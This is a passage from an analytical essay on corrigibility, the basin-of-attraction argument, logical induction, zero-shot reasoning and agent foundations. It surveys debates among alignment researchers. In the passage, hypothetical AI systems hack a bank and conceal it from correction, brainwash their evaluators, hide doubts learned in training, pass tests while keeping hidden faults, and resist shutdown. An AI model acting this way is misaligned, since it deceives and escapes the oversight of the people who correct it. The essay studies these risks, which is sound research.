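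Zhu accepts this limit in his FAQ, writing that Christiano isn't trying to build assistants that make centuries of philosophical progress. A thousand competent people working together for ten years could make substantial progress on metaphilosophy, and an AI assistant might offer similar benefits sooner and more cheaply.

Zhu also describes a way this could go wrong without any deception. An operator may find many lines of thought acceptable, and may end up with very different beliefs depending on which ones the assistant happens to follow. In Zhu's extreme example, an assistant accidentally persuades its operator to become a suicide bomber while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. Zhu calls this problem potentially severe but not fatal to the plan, partly because a very capable human assistant could have the same effect. He also suggests that more rational people can be led to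 fewer such conclusions, and that some may be rational enough to reach only correct ones if nobody is trying to mislead them. If so, the plan needs overseers like that. Nobody has a test to identify them, and people who have been led astray would presumably believe they qualify.

### A basin around corrigibility

Because distortions could build up over many rounds of training, Christiano wants each model to inherit something like extreme caution about whether it has understood its overseer, rather than an intact copy of a person's values. This caution is the main part of what he means by corrigibility, which covers much more than obeying an off switch.

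Caution could also get distorted, but Christiano has two intuitions about why it might survive. He thinks corrigibility has a simple core, which people could easily give to a powerful AI system even though human values are complicated. He also thinks a somewhat corrigible system will act to make itself more corrigible.

Christiano argues for the latter by considering which successors a system would prefer. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a system that had learned a distorted version of human values would pass on the distortion. A corrigible system would prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. He concludes that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that systems that start close enough to it tend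 to move closer. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is a fall.

A toy calculation shows what the basin would do. Suppose each round of training adds d units of error to a model's idea of what its overseer wants, and that the model and overseer together remove a fraction c of the error already there. Then

e[n+1] = (1 − c) × e[n] + d

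and the error settles at d/c. If d is 1 and c is 20%, it never rises above 5 units, whereas without correction it would reach 100 after a hundred rounds. Now suppose that a model stops cooperating with correction once its error passes 10 units. The process is safe when c is 20%, but if c is only 5% the error heads towards 20 and the model leaves the basin on the way. So the basin has to be wide compared with the errors that training introduces, and people have to find errors quickly enough.

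Christiano admits that his picture is a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would surely ruin its corrigibility, and developers have to build systems in which such changes are unlikely.

Zhu supports the idea by analogy with people he calls "epistemically corrigible". They care about the truth, know that they have biases and blind spots, and look for ways to notice and remove them. They also take strange ideas seriously. Over time their beliefs become more accurate, and they get better at forming them. Zhu imagines an AI assistant with the same attitude, but aimed at being helpful rather than finding the truth. Since many people seem to learn some version of this attitude, Zhu thinks it probably isn't too complicated for a powerful AI system to learn.

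People like this clearly exist, and they do seem to get better at reasoning. But most of the clear examples come from subjects where mistakes eventually show up. A philosopher who looks for errors may have only the same faulty judgment to find them with. Zhu also says that such people tend to reach the same, correct conclusions in the limit, but the pessimists doubt that this happens in philosophy.

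### Is the core simple?

Yudkowsky also thinks that corrigibility has a simple core, but he thinks people shouldn't rely on it unless it is simple enough for them to formalise and check. An AI system might learn the core from a few examples, seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, and then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent.

Christiano answers this in the postscript to *Corrigibility*. He doesn't expect anyone to write down the core in a form that a program could use, and doesn't think they need to. He hopes that a model will pick up corrigibility along with other good habits if people supervise the individual steps of its reasoning. Corrigibility would then shape how the model thinks, so the model would never re-examine it as a separate principle. He gives "maybe 50–50" odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility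 that people could state in advance and that would help them analyse AI systems.

In the same postscript, Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility, like anything else a model learns, can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and so can't be what protects against such failures. This is a large concession, because those are the conditions Yudkowsky is worried about. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* points out that current language-model agents mostly don't have the problems that MIRI's theory emphasises. This is some evidence that corrigible behaviour can be learned, but not that it would survive in a much more capable system.

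Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the core is simple. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he argues that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires an AI system to work out human values first. A rule against forcing people to do things does little if the system could get them to do the same things by more agreeable methods. To tell helpful advice from manipulation, it would need to know much about what people value in their own decision-making. Christiano replied that if there is a useful concept of corrigibility, it has "definitely not been pinned down yet", and that no known training method could be trusted to produce it.

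In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai raises a different worry, about where the model would learn corrigibility from. He compares corrigibility to translation. A good translator knows many things about a language that they can't put into words and can use only when they see whole sentences. Dai suspects that being helpful also depends on such knowledge, including a sense of what people are like and judgment about how to balance a request against the user's morals and the need to keep the user in control. If security amplification shows each worker only a small piece of the task, much of this knowledge goes unused. The resulting overseer might take ambiguous requests too literally without noticing that they are ambiguous.

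Dai's example is an assistant that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would disapprove. Christiano counts this as incompetence. He doesn't think anyone can prevent incompetence in general, but he expects a competent assistant to avoid such an easy case. He would call the assistant incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thinks such deliberate concealment is much easier to rule out than ignorance.

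Christiano also tries to build this into the questions that workers ask one another. A worker with an estimate V of the user's values should ask what to do given that V is only a best guess, which leaves a reason to check with the user. If the worker asked which behaviour is best according to V, the answer might be to stop the user from interfering. Even a worker who asks for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about possible drawbacks. But Christiano said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. His distinction answers Dai's charge that the assistant would be incorrigible, but not the charge that it would be bad at understanding people. Christiano himself says a system needs a certain level of competence to be in the basin at all.

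### What Christiano leaves open

In Christiano's plan, the model learns to predict approval and reason cautiously, developers design the rewards and audits, and people remain responsible for philosophical judgment.

Zhu's FAQ lists four major problems that Christiano considered open in 2018. One is making a model's thinking transparent, and another is dividing up tasks without creating a misaligned team. A third is getting worst-case guarantees that oversight will be reliable enough to keep distillation from producing a subversive model. The fourth is giving a formal account of corrigibility, ideally with a proof that the broad basin exists and that systems past some low threshold will land in it and stay there.

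Zhu describes the research as "not very close" to completion and says that these problems might be extraordinarily difficult. He adds that worst-case guarantees might require substantial progress on MIRI-style research. A formal account of corrigibility might require it too, because it could depend on formalising parts of good reasoning, such as how to be uncertain to the right degree. Since Christiano endorsed the FAQ, he seems closer to the pessimists on this point than the labels suggest. He expects learning to supply the behaviour but thinks people may need theory to know when they can trust it. He would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if it turned out that AI systems couldn't safely learn corrigibility or that corrigibility wasn't robust.

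### Later versions of the corrigibility argument

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that the basin exists but disagrees with Christiano about how to get a system into it. In *CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms argues that training a system to satisfy people's local preferences won't automatically make it corrigible, and that developers should instead make corrigibility its only goal. Potham and Harms (2025) apply the proposal to large general-purpose models, whose one overriding objective would be to empower a designated person to guide and correct them. A model with no other goal would have no competing reason to resist shutdown. But Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the proposal had led to essentially no empirical work, with no benchmarks or training runs.

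*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) is the most direct criticism of the basin idea. Gillen compares AI developers to people who have to build a cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and poor handling, and the tests stop revealing problems, but the ship still has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust. To prepare it for the storm, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory. The easiest response to bad behaviour is to train against it, but developers can't tell whether this has removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

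The toy calculation above can include this objection if we assume that nobody can detect a tenth of each round's new error. Correction holds the detectable error at 4.5 units, but the undetectable error grows by 0.1 units a round. The total therefore passes the limit of 10 after about 55 rounds, though tests would show a stable system for most of that time.

A corrigible model might notice its own hidden faults and report them. Gillen replies that the model is usually in the same position as its developers, because it is also guessing about conditions it hasn't met. One of his examples from human psychology is a person who follows a habit for years and, by the time they examine it and realize they don't endorse it, has already begun to drop it. A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the model has started to see a problem but still wants help with it, and another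 pointed out that people often lose their religion gradually. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases. The basin may therefore be real for faults that appear slowly but give little protection against sudden ones. Nobody knows how common each kind would be, although Gillen thinks the present approach is almost certain to fail.

Approval-directed training doesn't depend on amplification. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that work like brains, has never believed that iterated amplification would work well, but he thinks approval-directed training might. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, starts from the danger that a system rewarded for good evaluations will brainwash its evaluator. The proposed solution is to have the evaluator judge plans before the system acts, because a person who hasn't been brainwashed will give a low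 score to a plan to brainwash them.

Byrnes finds a human version of this in pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but he finds the idea unpleasant because the Hugh he imagines would be appalled. So it is at least possible for a generally intelligent mind to work this way. But Byrnes doesn't know how to solve two problems. The imagined Hugh may come to differ from the real one, and he can't assess ideas that the real one wouldn't understand. A commenter added that if the imagined person's approval diverges from what is good, no feedback will correct it. This seems especially serious in philosophy, where even the real Hugh's approval may be a poor guide.

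### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

Carlsmith's 2026 essay treats philosophy as part of the training problem. Part of philosophy is working out how a concept that people apply easily to ordinary cases applies to strange ones. For example, a philosopher may define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider a person who reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person's belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. The philosopher can change the definition or give up the intuition, and continues until principles and intuitions fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

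Carlsmith observes that a trained model has a similar task. It learns what honesty means from a limited range of examples and then has to be honest in situations unlike any of them. Powerful AI systems will meet many such situations, partly because they know and can do so much more than people. A model that behaves well in safe tests also needs to keep behaving well the first time it has a real opportunity to do harm.

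He asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than just correct philosophy because in ethics, and perhaps elsewhere, there may be no single correct way to extend a concept. People could still care a lot about having concepts extended their way, even though they can't say clearly what that way is. Teaching this to an AI system would be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics.

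Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy. It could predict how people would extend their ethics to a new case. The harder part is getting it to reason that way when it acts. He sees this mostly as a version of a problem developers face anyway, which is how to get AI systems to do good conceptual research when nobody can easily check the results. He allows that philosophy may be harder than other conceptual research.

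An AI system's concepts and reasoning don't have to match ours perfectly. Carlsmith imagines a system that has a slightly alien concept of honesty, "schmonesty", and extends it by a slightly alien kind of philosophy, "schmilosophy". The system could still be honest in every case that matters, just as two people with different ideas of honesty can both be honest. This is more likely if the system isn't trying to be as honest as possible, since maximising anything tends to lead to strange cases.

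He thinks a near match might not be good enough in the case of manipulation. A system trying to avoid manipulating someone often can't just ask them what counts. The situation may be too complicated for them to understand, or there may be no time. The system may also predict that the person would give opposite answers depending on how it phrases the question, so it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask.

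Carlsmith suggests teaching AI systems human-like philosophy by training them on excellent examples, especially of people extending a principle while making a real decision. Judging philosophy is often easier than producing good philosophy, so expert judgments could improve the training further, and scalable oversight might add to that improvement. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their values in contained experiments and see what they conclude.

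In a comment on the essay, Dai objected that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their beliefs and methods must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range, including the mistakes, and neither option is attractive. Carlsmith had compared this problem to the question of whose values an AI system should serve. But the comparison doesn't resolve the difficulty, because "human-like" is a useful target only if people know which human reasoning they would endorse after reflection, and philosophers disagree about that too. Another commenter suspected that building reflective equilibrium into the definition would be a mistake.

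Capability and disposition might also work against each other. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a good philosopher should currently be uncertain about the nature of values. If there might be objective moral facts, a system can't be sure that it is right to do what people want. Training that rewards complete commitment to people could therefore teach the system to suppress or hide such doubts. It might adopt the view that there are no moral facts because that view causes the least trouble in training. One reply was that developers could have some systems do philosophical research and others follow instructions. That would reduce the conflict, although somebody would still have to decide when to act on the research.

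### Could competence arise by default?

The boldest optimistic case is *Can AI do philosophy?* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. The pseudonymous author thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI systems would probably at least get closer than people do.

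One of their reasons is that philosophy needs no physical experiments, so AI systems could make progress quickly. But the systems could also go wrong quickly. Another reason is that superintelligent AI would provide an enormous amount of intellectual labour for inventing better ways to do philosophy. They acknowledge, however, that recognising a better way might require already having the answers.

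The most interesting argument from Bentham's Bulldog is an analogy with evolution. Solving puzzles in decision theory didn't help anyone leave more descendants, but selection for reproduction still produced general reasoning ability. People then used this ability to learn things they can't verify directly, such as the fact that stars continue to exist after they pass out of view. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks philosophers now know that logical positivism is false, although serious philosophers once believed it. If philosophical knowledge could arise as a by-product in people, it might arise in AI systems too, particularly if developers are trying to make them think clearly.

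The analogy gives some reason to expect competence on questions that people have more or less settled. It gives less reason to expect it on hard questions, where the same evolved ability has left philosophers in lasting disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog also raises the problem that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent with one another, so a system that began with bad intuitions could end up with a coherent but mistaken view. They say they could see it going either way.

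In case competence doesn't arise by default, they describe an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This resembles iterated amplification, except that humans grade only the first generation. It works only if graders can always recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, and only if better reasoning leads to the truth. The second condition may fail, since an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they converge, but systems that learned from the same human writing could easily share mistakes.

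They consider a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman arguably the most promising. Developers would train many superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. Developers would see which systems did best in subjects like mathematics and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those systems about philosophy. This would catch carelessness and many ordinary biases, but it couldn't separate two systems that differ only on questions with no checkable answer. For example, a system that takes one-in-a-trillion gambles seriously and one that ignores them could make identical forecasts for a century and still disagree completely about what to do with the future.

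## The case for a formal theory of good reasoning first

People can't use track records to tell apart two systems that differ only on questions nobody can check. They might be able to with an exact definition of good reasoning, by asking whether each system meets it. Alex Zhu argued for seeking such a definition in two posts in 2018. Both posts present Zhu's own interpretation of agent foundations, and someone who replied from MIRI's side disagreed with part of it.

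Zhu would be happy with an AI system made of neural networks that nobody can read, provided people could show that its reasoning meets certain formal conditions. His main example of such a condition is the logical induction criterion. In *My take on agent foundations*, he compares these conditions to the formal definition of a mathematical proof. Mathematicians proved things for two thousand years without that definition, but it let logicians settle questions about proof itself, such as whether some true statements have no proof. Zhu says people often mistake agent foundations for a plan to build an AI system out of parts, with one module for decisions and another for logical reasoning, which he expects would fail.

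### Logical induction

Standard probability theory describes uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, but it doesn't allow uncertainty about what follows from what a reasoner already knows. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if the digit is a 7, an ideal reasoner must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone with limited time to calculate will be much less sure, and the theory has no rule for how sure they should be.

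*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners like this, based on an imaginary stock market with one kind of share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices and has to trade at them, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

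Suppose the price of a statement swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader who buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents on every swing. After a million swings, the trader has made $200,000 without ever risking more than 40 cents. A reasoner who meets the standard therefore has to settle on a price eventually.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, gives the definition in stages. A pricing P assigns every sentence φ of a formal language a rational number P(φ) between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. A deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ …, and works like a slow theorem prover that adds to its list each day. A trader has a strategy for each day that turns the day's prices into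 buy and sell orders.

A trader's cash and shares on day n have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood to the sentences that is logically consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

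Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion. They list twelve properties people have wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed the criterion to secure only two, that a computer can carry out the reasoning and that efficient traders can't exploit it. The other ten turned out to follow. For instance, the reasoner learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digits. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

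Their algorithm is far too slow to use. Zhu doesn't count this against the work, because he thinks the algorithm matters mainly as proof that something can meet the criterion. Such proof is useful because it is easy to write a list of desirable properties that turn out to be impossible to satisfy together.

### Does the criterion rule out epistemic pits?

Zhu claims that the criterion is necessary and sufficient for never getting stuck in an epistemic pit "in the limit". If a reasoner stays wrong forever, its prices stay wrong in some regular way, and a trader who spots the pattern can profit from it forever. Conversely, if a trader can profit forever, the reasoner has an error that it never corrects. People could therefore ask whether an AI system's reasoning satisfies the criterion, which is an exact question, instead of the vague question of whether the system will get permanently stuck.

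But a guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't address most of what people worry about. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could believe nonsense for the first trillion days and still pass, since traders can make only a finite profit in that time. The criterion therefore allows any epistemic pit that eventually ends, however long it lasts. If an AI system reached a terrible conclusion about insects and acted on it for a century, a guarantee that it would eventually change its mind wouldn't be much comfort. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

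The criterion also covers only beliefs. The algorithm makes no decisions, even about what to think about next. Zhu also feared that a powerful reasoner might take a catastrophic step without realising it, and a reasoner with excellent beliefs about logic could still do that.

The largest gap concerns values. A trader can profit from a wrong price only if the deductive process eventually gives some reason to think it is wrong. When the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the criterion requires its price to settle strictly between 0 and 1, but doesn't determine where. And "insects have moral standing" isn't a sentence of arithmetic. Given a set of moral axioms, a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) would become very good at predicting what follows from them. But philosophers disagree about the axioms, and a reasoner could satisfy the criterion perfectly while being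 wrong about ethics forever. A commenter on Zhu's post argued similarly that philosophy has no foundations everyone accepts, so people can always challenge a theory by challenging its assumptions.

A commenter replying from MIRI's side described a more modest purpose for the research. They agreed that MIRI wanted conceptual clarity but denied that formal verification was a key motivation. They compared AI researchers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone has developed calculus or orbital mechanics. These people might get something off the planet with enough explosions, but to succeed on the first attempt they would need the basic theory, mainly to know what they were doing at all. Checking the finished rocket against a formal specification would be a much smaller benefit.

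If that is the aim, it matters less that logical induction guarantees so little, because engineers can learn what to look for even from a crude theory. But it is harder to tell when the research has succeeded. Developers could mistakenly believe they understood good reasoning well enough, whereas a proof that a system satisfies some condition is either correct or not.

### Zero-shot reasoning

Zhu's second argument, from July 2018, doesn't depend on logical induction. People can carry out very complicated plans, such as sending a rocket into space, but they usually need several attempts. The less a plan resembles anything they have done before, the more attempts they need. Zhu calls this few-shot reasoning. He wants a very powerful AI system to be capable of zero-shot reasoning, which means reasoning in new and complex ways, without trial runs, and with justified confidence that the reasoning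 is sound.

People can already do this in mathematics. A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof, even one that combines ideas in a way nobody has tried before. Zhu thinks people could even write an operating system as large as Windows this way and, without ever running it, be confident that it was free of certain kinds of bug. Careful human judgment is less dependable. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, once accepted proofs of both a result and its negation. Intel's Pentium chips had a division bug even though the company had every reason to make sure they could divide, and Intel now uses formal verification.

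It might seem that enough caution would do the same job for plans in general. Zhu replies with some arithmetic. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which have to work, and its designers think each is 99.9% reliable. They expect it to succeed with probability

0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

But suppose they have overlooked something about three of the steps, which are really only 80% reliable. The true probability is

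0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 50%

The problem is worse for longer plans. If a plan had 100 steps and the same proportion of bad ones, its designers would expect a 90% chance of success, but the actual chance would be about 3%. Extra care helps little if it goes to the wrong steps. Making the 17 good steps of the 20-step plan ten times as reliable would raise its chance of success only from 50% to 51%. Zhu thinks that even a billion people looking for errors could all miss the same ones, because human minds share blind spots. He wants something closer to a proof that the plan covers all the relevant cases, by which he means a way to check by algorithm whether a line of reasoning is sound. This wouldn't provide certainty, since any such proof would rest on assumptions about the world.

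The calculation shows that overlooked errors can ruin a plan, but it doesn't show that a formal theory would find them. A proof that a bridge will stand under certain loads covers only the loads somebody thought to include. Zhu would presumably answer that a good enough theory would also cover how to reason about cases nobody has listed, but nobody has formalised that part.

### Systems that build their successors

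Zhu thinks zero-shot reasoning matters most for an AI system that improves itself. Such a system designs a more capable successor, which designs another, and so on. If each had a 99.9% chance of passing on its goals intact, a chain of 1,000 successors would succeed only 37% of the time. Zhu therefore wants each system to have a much stronger basis for confidence than having thought hard and found no problem. He also worries about what he calls daemons, parts of a system that pursue their own goals and might exploit a small bug that everyone missed long before.

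The optimists might reply that AI systems could learn zero-shot reasoning in training, but Zhu argues that people don't have enough good examples to teach it. He also distinguishes doing something well from knowing exactly what doing it well means. Newton, for example, was extremely good at mathematics without a formal definition of a proof. An AI system might likewise learn to reason sensibly about itself and its surroundings, but that wouldn't guarantee how well it would reason in a new situation.

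The main obstacle may be the lack of a reliable way to check reasoning, rather than the number of examples. In formal mathematics, an AI system can learn from its own attempts because a proof assistant rejects the bad ones, and it can go well beyond the human proofs it started from. So training can produce reasoning better than any people could demonstrate, as long as something reliable checks it. This weakens Zhu's claim about examples but supports his wider argument, since a formal account of sound reasoning would make such checking possible outside mathematics.

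Zhu thinks AI systems could in principle work out the formal account themselves, but he can't imagine a task that demands more general intelligence than turning philosophical intuitions into formal theories. A system able to do it might already be dangerous. He also suspects that any superintelligent system would try to become a skilled zero-shot reasoner, because the skill is useful for almost any goal. He would be happy with that if an aligned system could do it without its values drifting, but he wouldn't trust it to.

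Zhu gives about a 20% chance that people need to formalise zero-shot reasoning before they can build AI systems capable of a "pivotal act", meaning an action that lastingly removes the danger from other people's AI. He gives about an 85% chance that they need to do so before building a self-improving AI system they can know is safe. So he thinks the world will probably get through the arrival of powerful AI without the theory, but will probably need it afterwards. He allows that the theory might be unnecessary even then, and would let a corrigible system improve itself if corrigibility had a simple core that models could learn, grew stronger as models became more capable, and kept daemons out. But he thinks it unlikely that all three conditions hold, and suspects that people might need the theory to find out.

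Zhu was fairly hopeful about the research itself, because in roughly a century people had formalised logic, computation, information, expected utility and causality. Wei Dai thought this list overstated the progress, because people were still very confused about what probabilities are, and decision theory had mostly stalled for about eight years. Zhu conceded that most of his examples came from the early and middle twentieth century, and that at the same rate the work might take at least another century.

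### Can repeated checking replace a theory?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system doesn't have to get everything right the first time if it can notice and undo its mistakes. Zhu seemed to him to be assuming an AI system that maximises an explicit goal, so that a small error in the goal could be fatal. Shah expected powerful systems to be less brittle. For example, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 played well despite a bug that penalised it for reaching level 25. A system could notice if a change made it work worse, and reverse it. It could also try the change on a copy of itself first, which people can't do when they consider altering their own brains.

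Zhu's example shows how much this could help. Suppose the designers notice whenever a step fails and can attempt it up to three times. A step that works 80% of the time on a single attempt now works 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), and the whole plan succeeds about 98% of the time, as its designers first thought. They don't need to know in advance which three steps are weak, but they must be able to see each failure and try again.

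Another commenter doubted that this would hold when a system changes the part of itself that does the checking. Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite its own rules, sometimes broke itself so badly that its programmer had to notice and restart it. A change might also alter a system's goals, so that the new version approves of the change. Shah thought the objection assumed a system much less sensible than a person. He argued that a system that understood how its parts fitted together would see that some changes could damage its ability to fix mistakes, and would be especially careful with those.

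Shah also questioned whether formal theories would protect against daemons. Researchers have argued that daemons would arise even in Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction with strong guarantees. Zhu replied that he was mainly worried about a different kind of daemon, which arises because an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. He agreed that daemons needed research of their own.

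Much of the disagreement was over how quickly AI would improve. Zhu imagined a self-improving system doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in hours. Shah thought the first AI system with general human-level ability had about zero chance of doing this. He expected people to keep giving such systems feedback, which would correct their course as they went. Over a billion years, even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster might be too high, but he thought people could spend some of the first 10,000 years working on that problem.

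In reply, Zhu conceded that zero-shot reasoning was probably not very helpful for the first such system, and that people could develop the theory later if they could hold off building an explosively self-improving one. Assuming countries managed to cooperate on advanced AI, he put the chance that they would also cooperate on delaying such a system at 50%, or something like 80% if progress was much slower. His main reason for starting early was now that a respected body of theory would make it easier to persuade governments to wait.

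Shah has the stronger argument about errors that people can see and survive, but his reply is much weaker for philosophical errors. If a system's view of which beings matter morally changes, no test score falls, and the people giving feedback may find the new view convincing too.

### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has largely moved on to other work. In comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. More recently, MIRI has spent its money on AI governance work and a book for the general public about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

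A few researchers elsewhere continue the work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey published that December, estimates that one to ten people work full time on "tiling agents", the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals, which is Zhu's problem of successors. It estimates that three work on the learning-theoretic agenda, another attempt at a mathematical theory of agents, and that 50 to 100 work on finding concepts such as deception inside existing models. The UK's AI Security Institute funds a related effort to prove that certain safety methods would work given enough data and training time. Like logical induction, this gives guarantees in the limit.

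The field's methods are also in dispute. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains that researchers like him don't run experiments because the powerful agents they study don't exist yet, and current models don't show the relevant behaviour. He compares the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before modern computers and didn't rely on experiments. One critic replied in a long comment that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. The critic added that people and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, so if a theory doesn't apply to either, there is no clear reason to expect it to describe future systems. A defender answered that thought experiments had given science many of its basic concepts, including some of Galileo's and Einstein's. But as the critic said, scientists later tested those ideas against observations.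 Altair's position would be easier to accept if the theory made a few predictions that someone could check now.

AI's success in mathematics has given some people new hope for theory. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a post from May 2026, predicted that AI would be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027 and that this ability would grow faster than AI's ability to do AI research. For a time, people's ability to verify what models do would then improve faster than the models themselves. The post argues that guarantees will be more valuable if alignment turns out to be hard, and that they are becoming easier to obtain. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures, so the forecast about mathematics has held up well. One commenter, reasoning much as Zhu does, expected safety to benefit most because developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping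 what works, while safety requires something that works every time. Another doubted this, since a full theory of how neural networks learn might also show people how to train more powerful ones.

Most of the objections were about what AI systems would be asked to prove. One commenter thought there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the dangers of advanced AI, because nobody knows how to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones. Another said that alignment needed better concepts more than it needed proofs. A 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, describes a similar problem within mathematics. A proof assistant can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026)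 argues that AI is quickly taking over the technical work in alignment research, leaving the choice of what to formalise as the main bottleneck. Africa didn't expect this to change within 18 months.

Reports from people doing the research fit this picture, although they come from the spring and summer of 2026 and AI has improved since. In the discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that they tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, they were almost always useless, producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. The researcher had noticed no significant difference with newer models but hadn't tested them carefully. Lorell was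 still testing them and had found them better at what earlier models could already do.

The May 2026 post accepted much of the criticism but argued that making proofs easier to produce also speeds up the search for concepts. A researcher could propose a definition, have an AI system derive its consequences, and drop the definition if they were absurd. In work on logical uncertainty, for example, one earlier proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements looked attractive until two researchers proved that no computer could even approximate it. An AI system might now find such a proof in an afternoon. It could also have shown quickly that ten desirable properties follow from the logical induction criterion, once somebody had thought of treating beliefs as prices.

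Even a good theory might be hard to apply to the systems that companies are building. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* (2026) doubts that anyone can give strong safety assurances, or give them in time, for a system that wasn't designed to be formally verifiable. Zhu had hoped that a formal criterion could apply to neural networks that nobody can interpret. But the logical induction criterion concerns an infinite sequence of prices, so no finite amount of testing can show that a network satisfies it. Someone would have to prove it from the network's structure, which nobody knows how to do for a large language model.

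## The case that philosophy must be understood before it is automated

Wei Dai wouldn't expect a large language model to be good at philosophy even if someone proved that it satisfied the logical induction criterion. He thinks MIRI could solve every problem on its agenda without learning what people do when they work on such problems, or how they recognise a solution. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how he came to care about this. He worked on probability, then looked for its foundations in decision theory, and then asked where decision theory came from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and nobody could tell him what doing philosophy was.

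Zhu wants a formal account of good reasoning, while Dai wants an account of philosophy itself, the activity that produces and evaluates such accounts. Dai thinks people who automate philosophy without an account of it won't be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

### Three designs

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai set out the options for an AI system powerful enough to determine what happens to most of the universe that people could ever reach. Such a system needs a correct account of which arrangements of matter are valuable, an ethical question whose answer depends on questions about consciousness and metaphysics. It also needs sound views in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it may go on making the same bad decisions forever.

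One option is to solve all these problems in advance and program in the answers, which Dai calls normative AI. This would be hard, since philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the system might ever face. Dai was more worried about the problems he couldn't name than the ones he could, such as how to treat agents that can be copied, or what a system should do when its picture of the world changes completely. For example, a system built to protect souls might conclude that souls don't exist.

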